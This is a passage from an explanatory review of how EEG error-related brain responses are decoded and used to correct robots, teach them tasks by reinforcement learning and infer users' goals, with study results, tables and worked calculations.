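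Plain accuracy, the share of all actions classified correctly, hides this problem. If 5 percent of actions are wrong, a program that labels every action correct is 95 percent accurate. Its balanced accuracy is only 50 percent, the same as guessing, because this measure averages the program's accuracy on correct actions (100 percent) and on errors (0 percent).

LDA can come close to behaving like such a program. Suppose we set the proportion of errors to 20 percent in the one-electrode example above. The term ln(π₁/π₀) becomes −1.39, and the threshold rises from 4 to about 21 microvolts. The decoder now recognises 98 percent of correct actions but only 9 percent of errors. Raising the threshold increases plain accuracy from 66 to 80 percent but lowers balanced accuracy from 66 to 54 percent. Chavarriaga and colleagues noticed that many published decoders also recognised correct actions better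 than errors, partly because the calibration sessions contained few errors. Common remedies are to give the rarer class more weight in training or to repeat its examples, and Poole and Lee used both.

A decoder with a lower balanced accuracy can still be more useful to a device. One that recognises 50 percent of errors and 98 percent of correct actions has a balanced accuracy of 74 percent, below the 80 percent of the decoder in the table. But if 5 in 100 actions are wrong, it would raise on average 2.5 true alarms and 1.9 false ones, which makes it far more useful for a robot that acts on each alarm.

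Some false alarms may not be pure noise. In Wyman and Hirshfield's data, the signal in windows that their decoder mistook for errors had the shape of a real error response but was smaller. This is partly because the method detects errors by their resemblance to a typical error response. However, a person reacting to something other than the robot's latest action could produce the same result.

### New sessions, tasks and people

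Before the Graz decoder could work, each volunteer had to complete 240 calibration trials, 72 of them with errors. The trials and the feedback after them took about 18 minutes, not counting pauses or fitting the cap. The experimenters had to make the robot err on purpose and know which trials were errors so they could label them.

It is unclear how long a calibration lasts. The review by Chavarriaga and colleagues cites two small studies in which decoders performed just as well several months later. The more recent *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that every decoder did worse on recordings from another day, though its task was harder and involved detecting perceived danger rather than error responses as such. On those recordings, the best decoder had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent and EEGNet had 67 percent. The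 electrodes' positions vary slightly between sessions, and the wearer's alertness changes too.

Instead of being calibrated repeatedly, a decoder can be updated during use. *EDAPT* (Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for brain-computer interfaces in general, taking under 200 milliseconds per update on ordinary hardware. For error responses, the difficulty is getting correct labels. In an experiment the computer has a record of which actions were wrong, but at home only the user knows.

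Decoders also lose accuracy on a new task. Poole and Lee recorded nine people with four electrodes while they watched or played two games, the obstacle game and one in which a square moved step by step towards a goal. Even between similar tasks, a decoder typically lost about 5 to 8 points of balanced accuracy. A decoder trained on people watching the obstacle game worked better on people playing it than on other recordings of watching, but transfer from playing to watching went much worse. Players probably respond more strongly, so a decoder trained on them may miss the weaker responses of spectators. This is a drawback for assistive robots whose users only watch.

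Differences in timing explain part of the accuracy lost when the task changes. A fixed time window that suits a cursor may miss a later response to a robot arm. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe an analysis of six people by Omedes and colleagues, in which decoders lost less accuracy between tasks if they used the strength of the theta rhythm instead of the exact shape of the wave.

Transferring a decoder to a new person is even harder. *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where two people's recordings look different although the task is the same, from concept shift, where the same pattern means an error in one person but not in another. Rescaling the signals may help with covariate shift but can't resolve concept shift. In Wyman and Hirshfield's work, EEGNet scored 0.79 to 0.87 without any data from the new user. If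 the decoder's outputs for errors and correct actions follow bell curves of equal width, these scores correspond to a balanced accuracy of roughly 72 to 79 percent at the best threshold.

In *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues, 2020), the Graz group tested a shared decoder live on eight people with spinal cord injuries, who might benefit from one, and eight able-bodied people. They trained the decoder on data from the 15 volunteers in the earlier experiment and adjusted only the alarm threshold to each new person, using the first 90 trials. Afterwards, they used the recordings to test a personal decoder for each participant.

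| Group | Decoder | Errors recognised | Correct trials without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord injury | Shared, live | 46.9% | 71.9% |
| Spinal cord injury | Personal, tested afterwards | 55.0% | 77.9% |
| Able-bodied | Shared, live | 56.4% | 77.9% |
| Able-bodied | Personal, tested afterwards | 71.5% | 86.1% |

The comparison somewhat favours the personal decoders, because the team chose their thresholds using the same recordings it tested them on. The averages also hide that the shared decoder beat chance only in the 11 of 16 participants who had clear error responses. The other five, four of the eight people with spinal cord injuries and one able-bodied participant, had no clear response. For three of these five, a personal decoder would not have helped either. Better algorithms can shorten calibration, but they can't recover a very weak response.

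A compromise is to train a decoder on many people and then adjust it with a little labelled data from the new user. The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) cites work in which this clearly outperformed the unadjusted shared decoder. Haxel and colleagues report that accuracy depended mainly on the total amount of training data, and much less on whether it came from many people or from many trials per person.

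### When sight, sound and touch disagree

Most of these experiments rely on sight alone, but a user may also hear a robot's motor or feel a brace push. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, tested how adding sound and touch affects decoding. Twelve people watched a computer-controlled figure move through a maze. Half a second before each junction, an arrow showed which way the figure should go, and the figure then either followed the arrow or went the wrong way. In some blocks, a tone, a vibration or both also indicated whether the move was correct. In others, these signals were reversed, so a wrong move came with the tone or weak vibration that normally meant a correct one. Participants pressed a button whenever they saw the figure go the wrong way.

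The team trained an extended version of EEGNet, with three parallel branches, on recordings from a single electrode. They also trained it to detect whether a tone or a vibration had been present.

| Feedback | Accuracy when the signals agreed | Accuracy when they conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Sight only | 81.7% | – |
| Sight and sound | 88.1% | 82.1% |
| Sight and touch | 89.9% | 86.3% |
| Sight, sound and touch | 91.2% | 86.5% (sound and touch both reversed) |

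Conflict lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points in these comparisons, and the differences were statistically significant. Reversing only the vibration in the three-sense condition made no significant difference. To confirm its actions with the right sound or vibration, a robot would have to know whether it had made a mistake, and in that case it would have little need for the user's EEG. This weakens the case for adding such signals, even if they were reliable.

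The accuracies are also hard to interpret because the team centred the window on the button press for errors, but on the figure's arrival at the junction for correct moves. The decoder could therefore have picked up brain activity related to pressing the button. Liu and colleagues found that the difference between the two kinds of trial was strongest over the front and middle of the head, as expected for an error response, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out that the movement contributed. A device without a button would also have to detect when the error happened.

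## How can the response teach a robot a task?

A robot can use a detected error response to undo the action it has just taken, or to change its policy so that it takes that action less often. Undoing an action helps immediately, but changing the policy takes many repetitions, and the user has to put up with mistakes while the robot learns.

### Correcting a single action

*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of immediate correction with Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. The participant sat half a metre away, and a light showed which of two targets the robot should reach for. Baxter first moved its arm sideways towards one of them, choosing the correct one 70 percent of the time. The computer then analysed 0.8 seconds of EEG. If it detected an error response, Baxter switched to the other target before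 reaching forward.

Five people took part in this live version, but the team left out one who had been meditating during the task. For the other four, the computer trained a decoder on the first 50 trials and then let it control the robot. The team later trained and tested another decoder on each person's full recordings, which did better than the live one but still classified only 64 percent of trials correctly. With two targets, Baxter reaches the right one only when the decoder is right, so this decoder would have brought it there 64 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent without the EEG. The team deliberately accepted some of this loss by setting the threshold to favour catching errors, reasoning that a missed error could injure someone.

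A second error response appeared when Baxter misread the person, for example by abandoning the correct target. It was easier to recognise than the first response and, on average, about twice as large. When Baxter had started towards the correct target, a decoder could tell with 87 percent accuracy whether it had then wrongly switched. Across both kinds of misreading, the accuracy was 74 percent. A robot could use this second response to correct its choice, but the team tested the idea only on recordings. When Baxter switched targets, its arm also changed direction and the face on its screen turned from neutral to embarrassed, so the decoder may have benefited from people's reactions to those changes as well as from their disapproval.

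Kim and colleagues point out that this kind of correction works only when there are two options. If an arm can move in four directions, an error response rules out one and leaves three. The robot then has to combine the responses to several attempts, as reinforcement learning does.

### Learning the way to a target

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) had twelve able-bodied volunteers teach three devices on different days. The first was a cursor that moved along a row of nine squares towards a target at one end. The second was a simulated robot arm that moved up, down, left or right between 13 positions. The third was a real arm that pointed at positions 15 centimetres apart on a transparent panel between it and the volunteer. The volunteers knew the target's location, which the device was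 not given, and they only had to watch and judge each move.

For calibration, each volunteer watched about 350 moves, 20 percent of them away from the target, which took 25 minutes on average. The team kept calibrating until the decoder beat chance in a practice run, so the results don't show how often a first calibration would have failed. In the test, the device started with random moves and made 100 moves for each target. Whenever it reached the target, it started again from a random position.

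| | Cursor | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live decoding accuracy | 73.8% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| Targets reached in 100 moves | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| Targets reached by moving at random | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Moves needed after learning, relative to the shortest route | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| New targets: number reached in 100 moves | – | 14.4 | 12.5 |

If all permitted starting positions were equally likely, a cursor that always moved the right way would have reached about 20 targets in 100 moves. The real cursor reached 12, even though it had to learn the way during those moves. After learning, the arms still took about twice as many moves as necessary, partly because the program kept choosing at least one move in five at random to explore.

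The new targets were on the left and right of the panel, while the calibration targets were at the top and bottom. The decoder carried over to the new targets without recalibration, but the robot started each run with an empty policy, so it kept nothing it had learned in earlier runs. A device that can already reach several places could use the responses to infer which one the user wants, as the next section describes.

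Training on targets in opposite directions also helps to keep the decoder from merely detecting where the eyes are moving. As a further check, the team tested whether the same decoder could tell apart the directions of moves that were all correct, or all wrong. It scored 52, 50 and 49 percent in the three experiments, no better than chance. The decoder's accuracy did not change significantly during a run, although the device was often wrong at first and made fewer errors as it learned. This fits the evidence that the response doesn't depend entirely on errors being unusual.

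### How the scores change

The devices learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a score *Q*(*x*, *a*) for every move *a* at every position *x*. After each move, the program updates the score with the rule

*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← *Q*(*x*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*x*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*x*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward, −1 if the decoder detected an error response and +1 otherwise, and max *Q*(*x*′, *a*′) is the best score available at the new position *x*′. The learning rate α controls how far one experience shifts the score, and the discount γ controls the weight given to later rewards. Iturrate and colleagues set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.4.

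Suppose the arm moves left from a certain position, the decoder detects an error response, and the best score at the new position is still 0. The score for "left" changes from 0 to

0 + 0.1(−1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0) = −0.1.

If the arm later makes the same move from the same position and the decoder detects another error, the score becomes

−0.1 + 0.1(−1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1) = −0.19.

The second update is slightly smaller because the score already reflects part of the penalty. Now suppose the arm moves up, the decoder detects nothing, and the best score at the new position is 0.2. The score for "up" rises to 0.1(1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.108, of which 0.008 comes from the best score at the new position. In many reinforcement learning tasks, the reward comes only at the end, and its effect has to spread back to earlier steps in this way. With EEG, the user judges every step, so the robot can learn a useful policy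 while giving little weight to future rewards.

### Is better-than-chance decoding enough?

Iturrate and colleagues argue that the decoder does not have to be very accurate and that any performance reliably above chance is enough for learning. To test this, let *s* be the share of errors that the decoder recognises and *c* the share of correct actions. A correct action earns +1 with probability *c* and −1 otherwise, which averages 2*c* − 1. A wrong action earns −1 with probability *s* and +1 otherwise, which averages 1 − 2*s*. The difference between them is

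(2*c* − 1) − (1 − 2*s*) = 2(*s* + *c* − 1).

When a robot repeatedly faces a single choice, the right action earns more reward in the long run than a wrong one, as long as the decoder has a balanced accuracy above 50 percent and is equally reliable for every action.

However, learning may take too long for a user. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, prove that Q-learning can find the best policy despite randomly flipped rewards if the program corrects for the known flip rates. Their upper bound on the amount of experience needed is proportional to 1/(*s* + *c* − 1)². This makes sense because, as *s* + *c* approaches 1, the gap between the average rewards the program receives for good and bad actions shrinks, while the random variation stays about as large.

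| Share of errors and of correct actions recognised | Experience needed, relative to perfect feedback |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 times |
| 74% | 4.3 times |
| 60% | 25 times |
| 55% | 100 times |

These figures come from a bound, so they are only a guide to how much noise slows learning, and real learning may be faster. But they suggest that a decoder at 55 percent would be of little use to someone who has to watch every move.

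Correcting for flip rates also matters when a task has several steps. Suppose a decoder recognises 90 percent of correct moves but only 60 percent of errors. A correct move then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one −0.2. A robot one step from its target can finish the task and earn 0.8. It can also step away and come back, earning −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, and repeat this indefinitely. Going back and forth earns more than finishing if the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, is above about 0.72. Iturrate and colleagues used 0.4, well below that threshold. With perfect feedback, each detour would earn −1 + 1 = 0, so it would never increase the total reward.

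Wang and colleagues' correction removes the problem by changing the rewards. For this decoder, it replaces +1 with 1.4 and −1 with −2.6. A correct move then earns 0.9 × 1.4 − 0.1 × 2.6 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.4 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 2.6 = −1, just as with perfect feedback. The program needs *s* and *c* to calculate these rewards. Calibration gives estimates, but the true values can drift afterwards.

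*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested random errors on a larger scale, by training a language model to write short Python programs and randomly reversing some of the test results it learned from. When the results for all attempts at a problem were reversed together, a reversal rate of 20 percent lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty was larger than that. A rate of 40 percent lowered it substantially. The pattern of errors also mattered. With 10 percent reversals, the best average score was 0.89 when they affected all attempts at a problem together and 0.86 when they affected individual attempts, though the second figure comes from only two training runs. The researchers drew new random reversals each time a problem came up, so the tests never consistently misjudged the same problem.

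### Mistakes tied to particular actions

An EEG decoder may well misjudge the same action repeatedly. However, *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), a method for learning from a teacher's unreliable judgements, assumes every judgement is equally likely to be flipped. The calculation above makes a similar assumption, since it uses the same *s* and *c* for every action.

Suppose that in nine decisions out of ten, a decoder recognises 90 percent of errors and 90 percent of correct actions. In the tenth, the right move is a quick lift that startles the user, and the decoder mistakes it for an error 70 percent of the time. The wrong move is slow and unremarkable, and the decoder detects an error only 40 percent of the time. If the robot receives −1 when the decoder detects an error and +1 when it doesn't, the average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for the right move and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the wrong one. The robot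 therefore learns the wrong move, and more practice makes that preference more stable. If right and wrong moves are spread evenly over the ten decisions, the decoder still recognises 85 percent of errors and 84 percent of correct actions overall, so even a high average accuracy can't rule out this kind of failure.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, explain why a robot cannot solve this problem by itself. In one of their examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. From its rewards alone, the robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues prove that, if any reward could be wrong in any way, every learning method has a worst-case loss at least half that of the worst possible method.

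A screen that hides a robot arm from its user could have the same effect as the shower. The user would not react to mistakes behind the screen, so the arm would earn +1 for them. To solve such problems, the robot needs more information, such as situations in which its designers have made sure that the reward is correct. For EEG, researchers could start by reporting the decoder's accuracy separately for each kind of movement.

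The recordings of Iturrate and colleagues give a reason to do so. The direction of a move alone had no significant effect on the size of the main waves. But the difference between responses to wrong and correct moves depended on direction for the simulated arm, and for the negative wave with the real arm. Some directions may therefore have been easier to judge from the EEG than others, but the robots still learned the task.

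### Learning what gestures mean

A robot can also use error responses to learn its user's commands. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, people made one of three hand gestures to send a robot arm left, right or forward. A sensor measured which way the palm faced and how far the hand was closed, but the robot had no preset link between gestures and actions. After each gesture, the robot chose an action while the person watched, and the decoder checked the EEG for an error response.

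Each gesture called for a single action, so the robot did not have to plan ahead. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. The learning program, a modified version of a method called LinUCB, gives every action the score

θᵀ*x* + α√(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*)

and takes the action with the highest one. The list *x* contains the measurements of the current gesture. The first term predicts the reward, using weights θ fitted to earlier rewards for that action. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the robot tries the action with similar gestures, because each attempt enlarges the matrix *A*. The constant α, which is unrelated to the learning rate in Q-learning, sets the size of the bonus and was 2 in this experiment.

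The program received a reward of 1 when the decoder found no error response and 0 when it found one. A reward of 0 still discourages an action. Suppose a gesture produces a single measurement, equal to 1, and the program uses standard LinUCB. An untried action scores 2, all of it bonus. If the robot tries the action and receives 0, the score falls to 1.41 because the bonus shrinks, and the robot will prefer any action it has not yet tried. If it receives 1, the bonus also falls to 1.41, but the predicted reward rises to 0.5, so the score is 1.91.

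Only the reward of 1 raises the prediction, so missing an error and rewarding the wrong action does more harm than withholding a reward from the right action after a false alarm. The team therefore had the decoder check two overlapping stretches of EEG after each action and gave the reward only if neither contained an error response.

Seven people taught a simulated robot and seven taught a real one, with two people taking part in both.

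| | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average balanced accuracy of the decoder | 91% | 90% |
| Range between people | 84–99% | 73–98% |
| Actions per person | 90 | 60 |
| Correct robot actions | 89% | 92% |

The simulated robot made significantly fewer errors in the second half of the session than in the first. In the real-robot sessions, people chose their gestures freely, so the team filmed them to check afterwards which actions had been correct. The decoder recognised errors least often for two people, at 50 and 57 percent, and their robots also made the most wrong actions.

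Before each session, however, the team had shown the program every gesture three times with perfect feedback. A single participant also taught the simulated robot without this preparation, and learning remained stable. With the preparation, the real robot made only 34 errors with all seven people combined. A figure such as "100 percent of errors recognised" is therefore based on four or five errors in one person, and the difference between 90 percent here and 74 percent in Iturrate and colleagues' experiment is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues used 64 electrodes instead of 16, which may have helped, and their robots made fewer errors from the start, which may have made each error more surprising.

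### When the user adds a new command

The same laboratory then tested whether a robot could keep learning when its user wanted something new (Kim, Kirchner and Kirchner, 2020, *Flexible online adaptation of learning strategy using EEG-based reinforcement signals*). Eight people began with the three earlier gestures and added a fourth, for "upward", partway through. In most sessions, a tone after 30 of the 90 actions signalled that they could start using it. The penalty for a detected error was now −0.25 instead of 0. Each person taught the robot both with and without a few examples learned in advance.

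Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020), in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, analysed the same sessions in more detail.

| | No examples in advance | A few examples in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong robot actions | 31.8% | 12.6% |
| Errors that the decoder missed | 37.3% | 28.8% |
| Correct actions that it mistook for errors | 13.6% | 10.5% |

These rates correspond to balanced accuracies of about 75 and 80 percent, well below the 91 percent in the first experiment. The robot still learned in both conditions, except with one person when it had no examples. Everyone did the sessions with examples before those without, so tiredness may explain part of the difference between the columns.

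Adding a fourth gesture did not disrupt what the robot had already learned. When the robot had examples, its errors rose slightly after the fourth gesture appeared and then fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Without examples, the robot was still learning the first three gestures when the fourth appeared, and its errors continued to fall.

Without examples, the number of errors the decoder missed had a correlation of 0.93 with the number of wrong actions the robot took. That figure is inflated, because the decoder has more errors to miss when the robot makes more of them. The share of errors missed is a fairer measure. Its correlation with wrong actions was 0.71 without examples and 0.21 with them, and the second was not statistically significant. A robot that has already learned roughly what to do seems to depend less on the decoder catching every error.

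Changing the meaning of an old gesture, which these experiments did not test, is harder than adding a new one. LinUCB gives old and new experiences equal weight. In the single-measurement example, now with the 2020 settings (α = 1 and a penalty of −0.25), suppose the robot has received 30 rewards for going left after a certain gesture, and has tried going right once and received a penalty. If the user now wants the gesture to mean "right", the decoder has to detect 24 errors before the robot tries going right again. Q-learning with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 replaces old experience faster. A score that has settled at 1 drops below zero after seven detected errors, if the update ignores later rewards. However, a run of false alarms can also erase correct learning more quickly.

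The sensor also recorded the wrong gesture in about 6 percent of trials, an error that better EEG decoding could not fix. If someone signals "left" and the sensor records "right", a well-trained robot goes right. The person sees a mistake and the decoder correctly detects the error response, but the program then penalizes the correct pairing of the "right" gesture with the action "right".

*Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* lists nine such misreadings from one participant's session. The sensor recorded "upward" as "forward" in four of them and "left" as "right" in another four. In eight of the nine cases, the robot did what the recorded gesture called for. The decoder detected an error response in six of these eight and so penalised a correct pairing of gesture and action. In the other two, it missed the person's reaction, and the robot received the correct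 reward.

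## Can a device infer the user's goal instead of learning each movement?

Many robots can plan a path to any object within reach without a person's help, and error responses can help them infer which object the user wants. Inferring the goal draws more information from each response than learning moves from rewards. If a step to the left triggers an error response, every goal on the left becomes less likely at once, whereas Q-learning would lower only the score for that move at that position.

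### Updating the probabilities

Suppose an arm can fetch a cup on the left (A) or a phone on the right (B), and the user is equally likely to want either. The decoder classifies 75 percent of errors and 75 percent of correct actions correctly. The arm moves towards A, and the decoder detects an error. The chance of this is 75 percent if the user wants B, but only 25 percent if the user wants A. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance of the observed result under that goal, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

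P(B | error) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75.

If the arm continues towards A and the decoder detects another error, the same calculation raises the probability of B from 75 to 90 percent. A third error would raise it to 96 percent. If the decoder instead found no error on the third move, the probability would fall back to 75 percent. The arm can keep gathering evidence until one goal's probability passes a threshold.

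The calculation also takes into account which kind of mistake the decoder tends to make. If a decoder recognises 50 percent of errors and 98 percent of correct actions, a detected error multiplies the odds against the goal that the arm is approaching by 0.5/0.02 = 25. When the decoder detects no error, this multiplies the odds in favour of that goal by only 0.98/0.5, or about 2. Rewards of −1 and +1 would give both results equal weight.

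Multiplying the evidence in this way is valid only if the decoder's mistakes are independent. If a noisy motor startles the user on every move towards A, the second detection adds no new evidence, and the program assigns too high a probability to B.

### Goals that are missing or change

The probabilities add up to 1 across the goals on the program's list, even if the user wants something else. Suppose the user of the arm above wants a pair of glasses on a shelf and objects to every move towards A or B. The arm always heads for the more likely goal and commits to it once its probability reaches 96 percent. Each detected error shifts probability to the other goal, but the decoder misses a quarter of the errors, and eventually it misses enough for one goal to reach 96 percent. This takes 33 moves on average, and the arm then fetches the wrong object. When the user's goal is on the list, the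 arm needs between five and six moves on average and chooses correctly 96 percent of the time.

An unusually long search is therefore a warning that the list may be incomplete. But the device gets no such warning if the missing goal lies just beyond B, because the user approves of every step towards B and objects only when the arm stops there.

A designer could add "none of these" to the list, an option under which every move is wrong. If all three options start out equally likely, one detected error on a move towards A and one on a move towards B raise the probability of "none of these" from 33 to 60 percent, at which point the arm could stop and ask the user.

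A user who changes their mind causes a similar problem. After ten responses in favour of B, the simple calculation needs eleven in favour of A before A becomes the more likely goal. If the program assumes a 5 percent chance before each move that the user has switched, three responses in favour of A are enough, although the probability it calculates for any goal can then never get quite as close to 100 percent. *Towards Probabilistic Inference of Human Motor Intentions by Assistive Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a robot that infers from EEG whether its user wants to speed up or slow down. The method makes the related assumption that the user's intention is likely to persist, but only for a short time.

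### Finding one square among 400

In 2023, researchers at the University of Sheffield tested goal inference on a simulated robot that had a map but no information about the target. They used recordings from people who had watched a cursor move along a row of nine squares, with one action every two seconds. When the cursor was not on the target, it moved closer 70 percent of the time, moved away 20 percent of the time and otherwise marked the wrong square as the target.

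For each person, the team trained a decoder to distinguish four events: moving closer, reaching the target, moving further away and stepping off the target. This is hard to do. In an earlier test, the team's four-way classification was right an average of 44 percent of the time on one dataset and 36 percent on another.

After each move in the simulation, the software drew a recorded response to the same kind of event from data it had not used for training. It classified the response and updated the probability that each square was the target, allowing for how often that person's decoder confused each event with the others. The robot then stepped towards the most likely square. Once the probability for its current square passed a threshold, the robot marked that square as the target. Another decoder then checked the response to the marking, and the robot resumed its search if the decoder classified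 that response as a reaction to a mistake.

The team excluded two of the original ten people for lack of clean recordings, then ran 1,000 searches on each grid for each of the remaining eight. The table shows the share of targets found and, for successful searches only, the number of steps relative to the starting distance.

| Method | 9 squares: found | 9 squares: steps | 400 squares: found | 400 squares: steps |
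|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 6.2% | 4.4 | 0.2% | 72.4 |
| Reacting only to the latest response | 54.9% | 3.9 | 6.4% | 6.4 |
| Bayesian, lowest threshold | 61.5% | 3.3 | 62.0% | 7.8 |
| Bayesian, highest threshold | 98.4% | 9.6 | 98.0% | 12.6 |

Combining the evidence barely changed accuracy on the small grid at the lowest threshold, but made a large difference on the grid of 400 squares. However, reaching the high accuracy is slow. It takes 12.6 times as many steps as the starting distance, so a target ten steps away would take about 126 steps, or four minutes at the original pace.

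The check after marking a target was particularly useful at the lowest threshold. Without it, the robot found only 30 percent of the targets on the small grid. Distinguishing four events instead of two, right and wrong, mostly saved steps and rarely changed the accuracy significantly.

No one watched these searches, so the software drew each response for the large grid at random from those of people who had seen only a row of nine squares. The responses therefore could not weaken as a viewer grew tired or bored, and the decoder's mistakes were independent, as the calculation assumes. The 98 percent figure is probably optimistic for a live user for these reasons. The true target was also always on the list, since every square was a candidate.

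### Inferring the goal without calibration

Goal inference can also supply the labels needed to train a decoder. *Shared-control brain-computer interface for a two dimensional reaching task* (Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, 2013) used error responses to guide a cursor to a target after an ordinary calibration session. *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) then removed that session.

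Their program considers each possible target in turn. If the target were the top right corner, for example, each earlier move would have been either right or wrong, so the program labels the recorded responses that way and trains a decoder on them. It then tests how well the decoder predicts the labels of responses left out of the training. The labels for the true target should match real differences in the EEG, while those for most other targets mix responses to good and bad moves.

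A target in the opposite corner is harder to exclude, because assuming it is the goal can reverse the labels, which may then fit just as well. The cursor could signal that it had reached the goal, which helped to distinguish such cases. The program also favoured the labelling in which "errors" had the stronger EEG signal, as they do on average.

Eight people tested the system live on a grid of 25 squares. The cursor made 500 actions in about 50 minutes. The cursor took an average of 165 actions to reach the first target and about 60 to reach each later one, because by then the decoder had learned from earlier responses. For comparison, the team used the same recordings to simulate a system with ordinary calibration.

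| | No calibration, live | Ordinary calibration, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before reaching the first target, including calibration | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets reached | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Wrong targets reached | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Without calibration, people reached more targets in the same time, but nearly one in five was wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a cursor but not for a robot arm carrying hot soup. The program also compared its confidence only across a fixed list of targets, and the team warns that users should not change their target partway through.

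### Steering a cursor without knowing it

In 2016, Zander, Krol and colleagues showed in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* that people could guide a cursor with their brain responses without knowing it. The cursor jumped between points on a grid, in up to eight directions, and the target was always in a corner. Participants were asked to judge whether each move was acceptable for reaching the target and to press one of two keys to answer. The computer recorded the key presses but did not use them to steer. Because participants were deliberately judging every move, their reactions were not entirely spontaneous. Using their brain responses to move the cursor without their knowledge also raises a question of consent.

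Nineteen people watched 600 random moves for calibration, and sixteen of them went on to the live test. The program made a direction more likely each time the decoder classified a move in that direction as correct, and less likely each time it classified one as incorrect. The table gives the median number of moves needed to reach the target.

| | 4 × 4 grid | 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 27 | 90 |
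| Guided by EEG | 13 | 23 |
| Guided by perfect feedback, simulated | 10 | 14 |

The cursor therefore arrived in about half as many moves on the small grid and a quarter as many on the large one, which participants had not seen during calibration. The shortest routes took two and four diagonal moves, respectively. Even with perfect feedback, the cursor could not match them, because the program had to learn the direction as it went and still chose its moves partly at random.

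This method is between learning every move and inferring a goal. The program kept one set of preferences for the eight directions and used it across the whole grid, so each response affected its choices everywhere. That works well for a target in a corner. If the target were in the middle, the best direction would change as soon as the cursor passed the target, and the program would need to estimate the target's position.

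A peak in the response, at about 180 milliseconds over the front of the head, also changed steadily with the angle between the cursor's movement and the direct line to the target. Neighbouring angles were easiest to tell apart when the move was nearly right, and the differences were not significant at 124 degrees or more. Zander and colleagues trained the decoder only on moves straight towards the target and moves at least 135 degrees off course, but its output also followed the angles in between. The program that steered the cursor used only a yes or no from the decoder. A program that used the full output could infer more from each move, since a slightly wrong direction suggests a different target from a completely wrong one.

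However, the target stood out visually, and good moves always went towards it while bad ones went away from it. The decoder could have been detecting this difference instead of the participants' judgement. *Classifier Visualisation Reveals Salience, Valence, and Serial Dependency* (Krol, Pawlitzki and colleagues, 2022) separated the two by telling participants in one condition that moves towards the highlighted point were good, and in another that they were bad. Judgement and visual prominence both contributed to the signal, and they involved different areas of the brain. *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control*, an earlier test with eight people, reached a similar conclusion. A decoder for assistive robots would therefore need calibration tasks in which the right move is sometimes away from the most noticeable object.

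### When the person adapts too

In all these experiments, the user's goal stayed the same while the program searched for it. In *Human-agent co-adaptation using error-related potentials*, Ehrlich and Cheng (2018) instead studied a game with no correct behaviour for the robot to discover. A small humanoid robot secretly chose one of three objects and shifted its gaze between the objects and the player. The player guessed which object it had chosen, and a light then revealed the answer. If the decoder detected an error response to the light, the program made the gaze shifts it had just used less likely; otherwise, it made them more likely. Meanwhile, the player could learn what the robot's gaze meant.

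Sixteen people completed the experiment, but the decoder failed to calibrate for three of them. For the other thirteen, it classified 81.8 percent of responses correctly in live use. Each run lasted 50 games and began with random gaze, so at first players could guess correctly only a third of the time. In the three runs where players entered their guesses, the median player was right in 90, 70 and 80 percent of the last ten games. Players also needed to see fewer gaze shifts before deciding.

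Many individual runs failed, which the averages don't show. Ehrlich and Cheng counted a run as successful if the player guessed at least 70 percent correctly in three consecutive blocks of ten games. Ten of the thirteen people managed this at least once, but only 16 of the 39 runs met the standard. The three people whose decoders had failed showed no notable improvement, which suggests that players did not improve simply by getting used to the robot.

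In most of the successful runs, the robot developed one of two kinds of gaze. It either kept looking at the chosen object, much as it had during calibration, or looked back and forth between the object and the player, as if nodding. The researchers had not expected the second kind. Either could work as long as the player understood it. Which one developed probably depended partly on which gaze shifts happened to occur often in the early games.

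A program that assumed a fixed goal would misinterpret these responses. Suppose the robot looks most at an object that it has not chosen. A new player guesses that object and sees a mistake, but a player who has worked out the pattern guesses correctly. The same gaze evokes an error response early in the run and none later. Bayesian inference with a fixed goal would treat the two results as conflicting evidence about what the player wanted, when the player had learned the pattern. To interpret the responses correctly, the program would also have to estimate what the player believes about the robot and how that belief changes.

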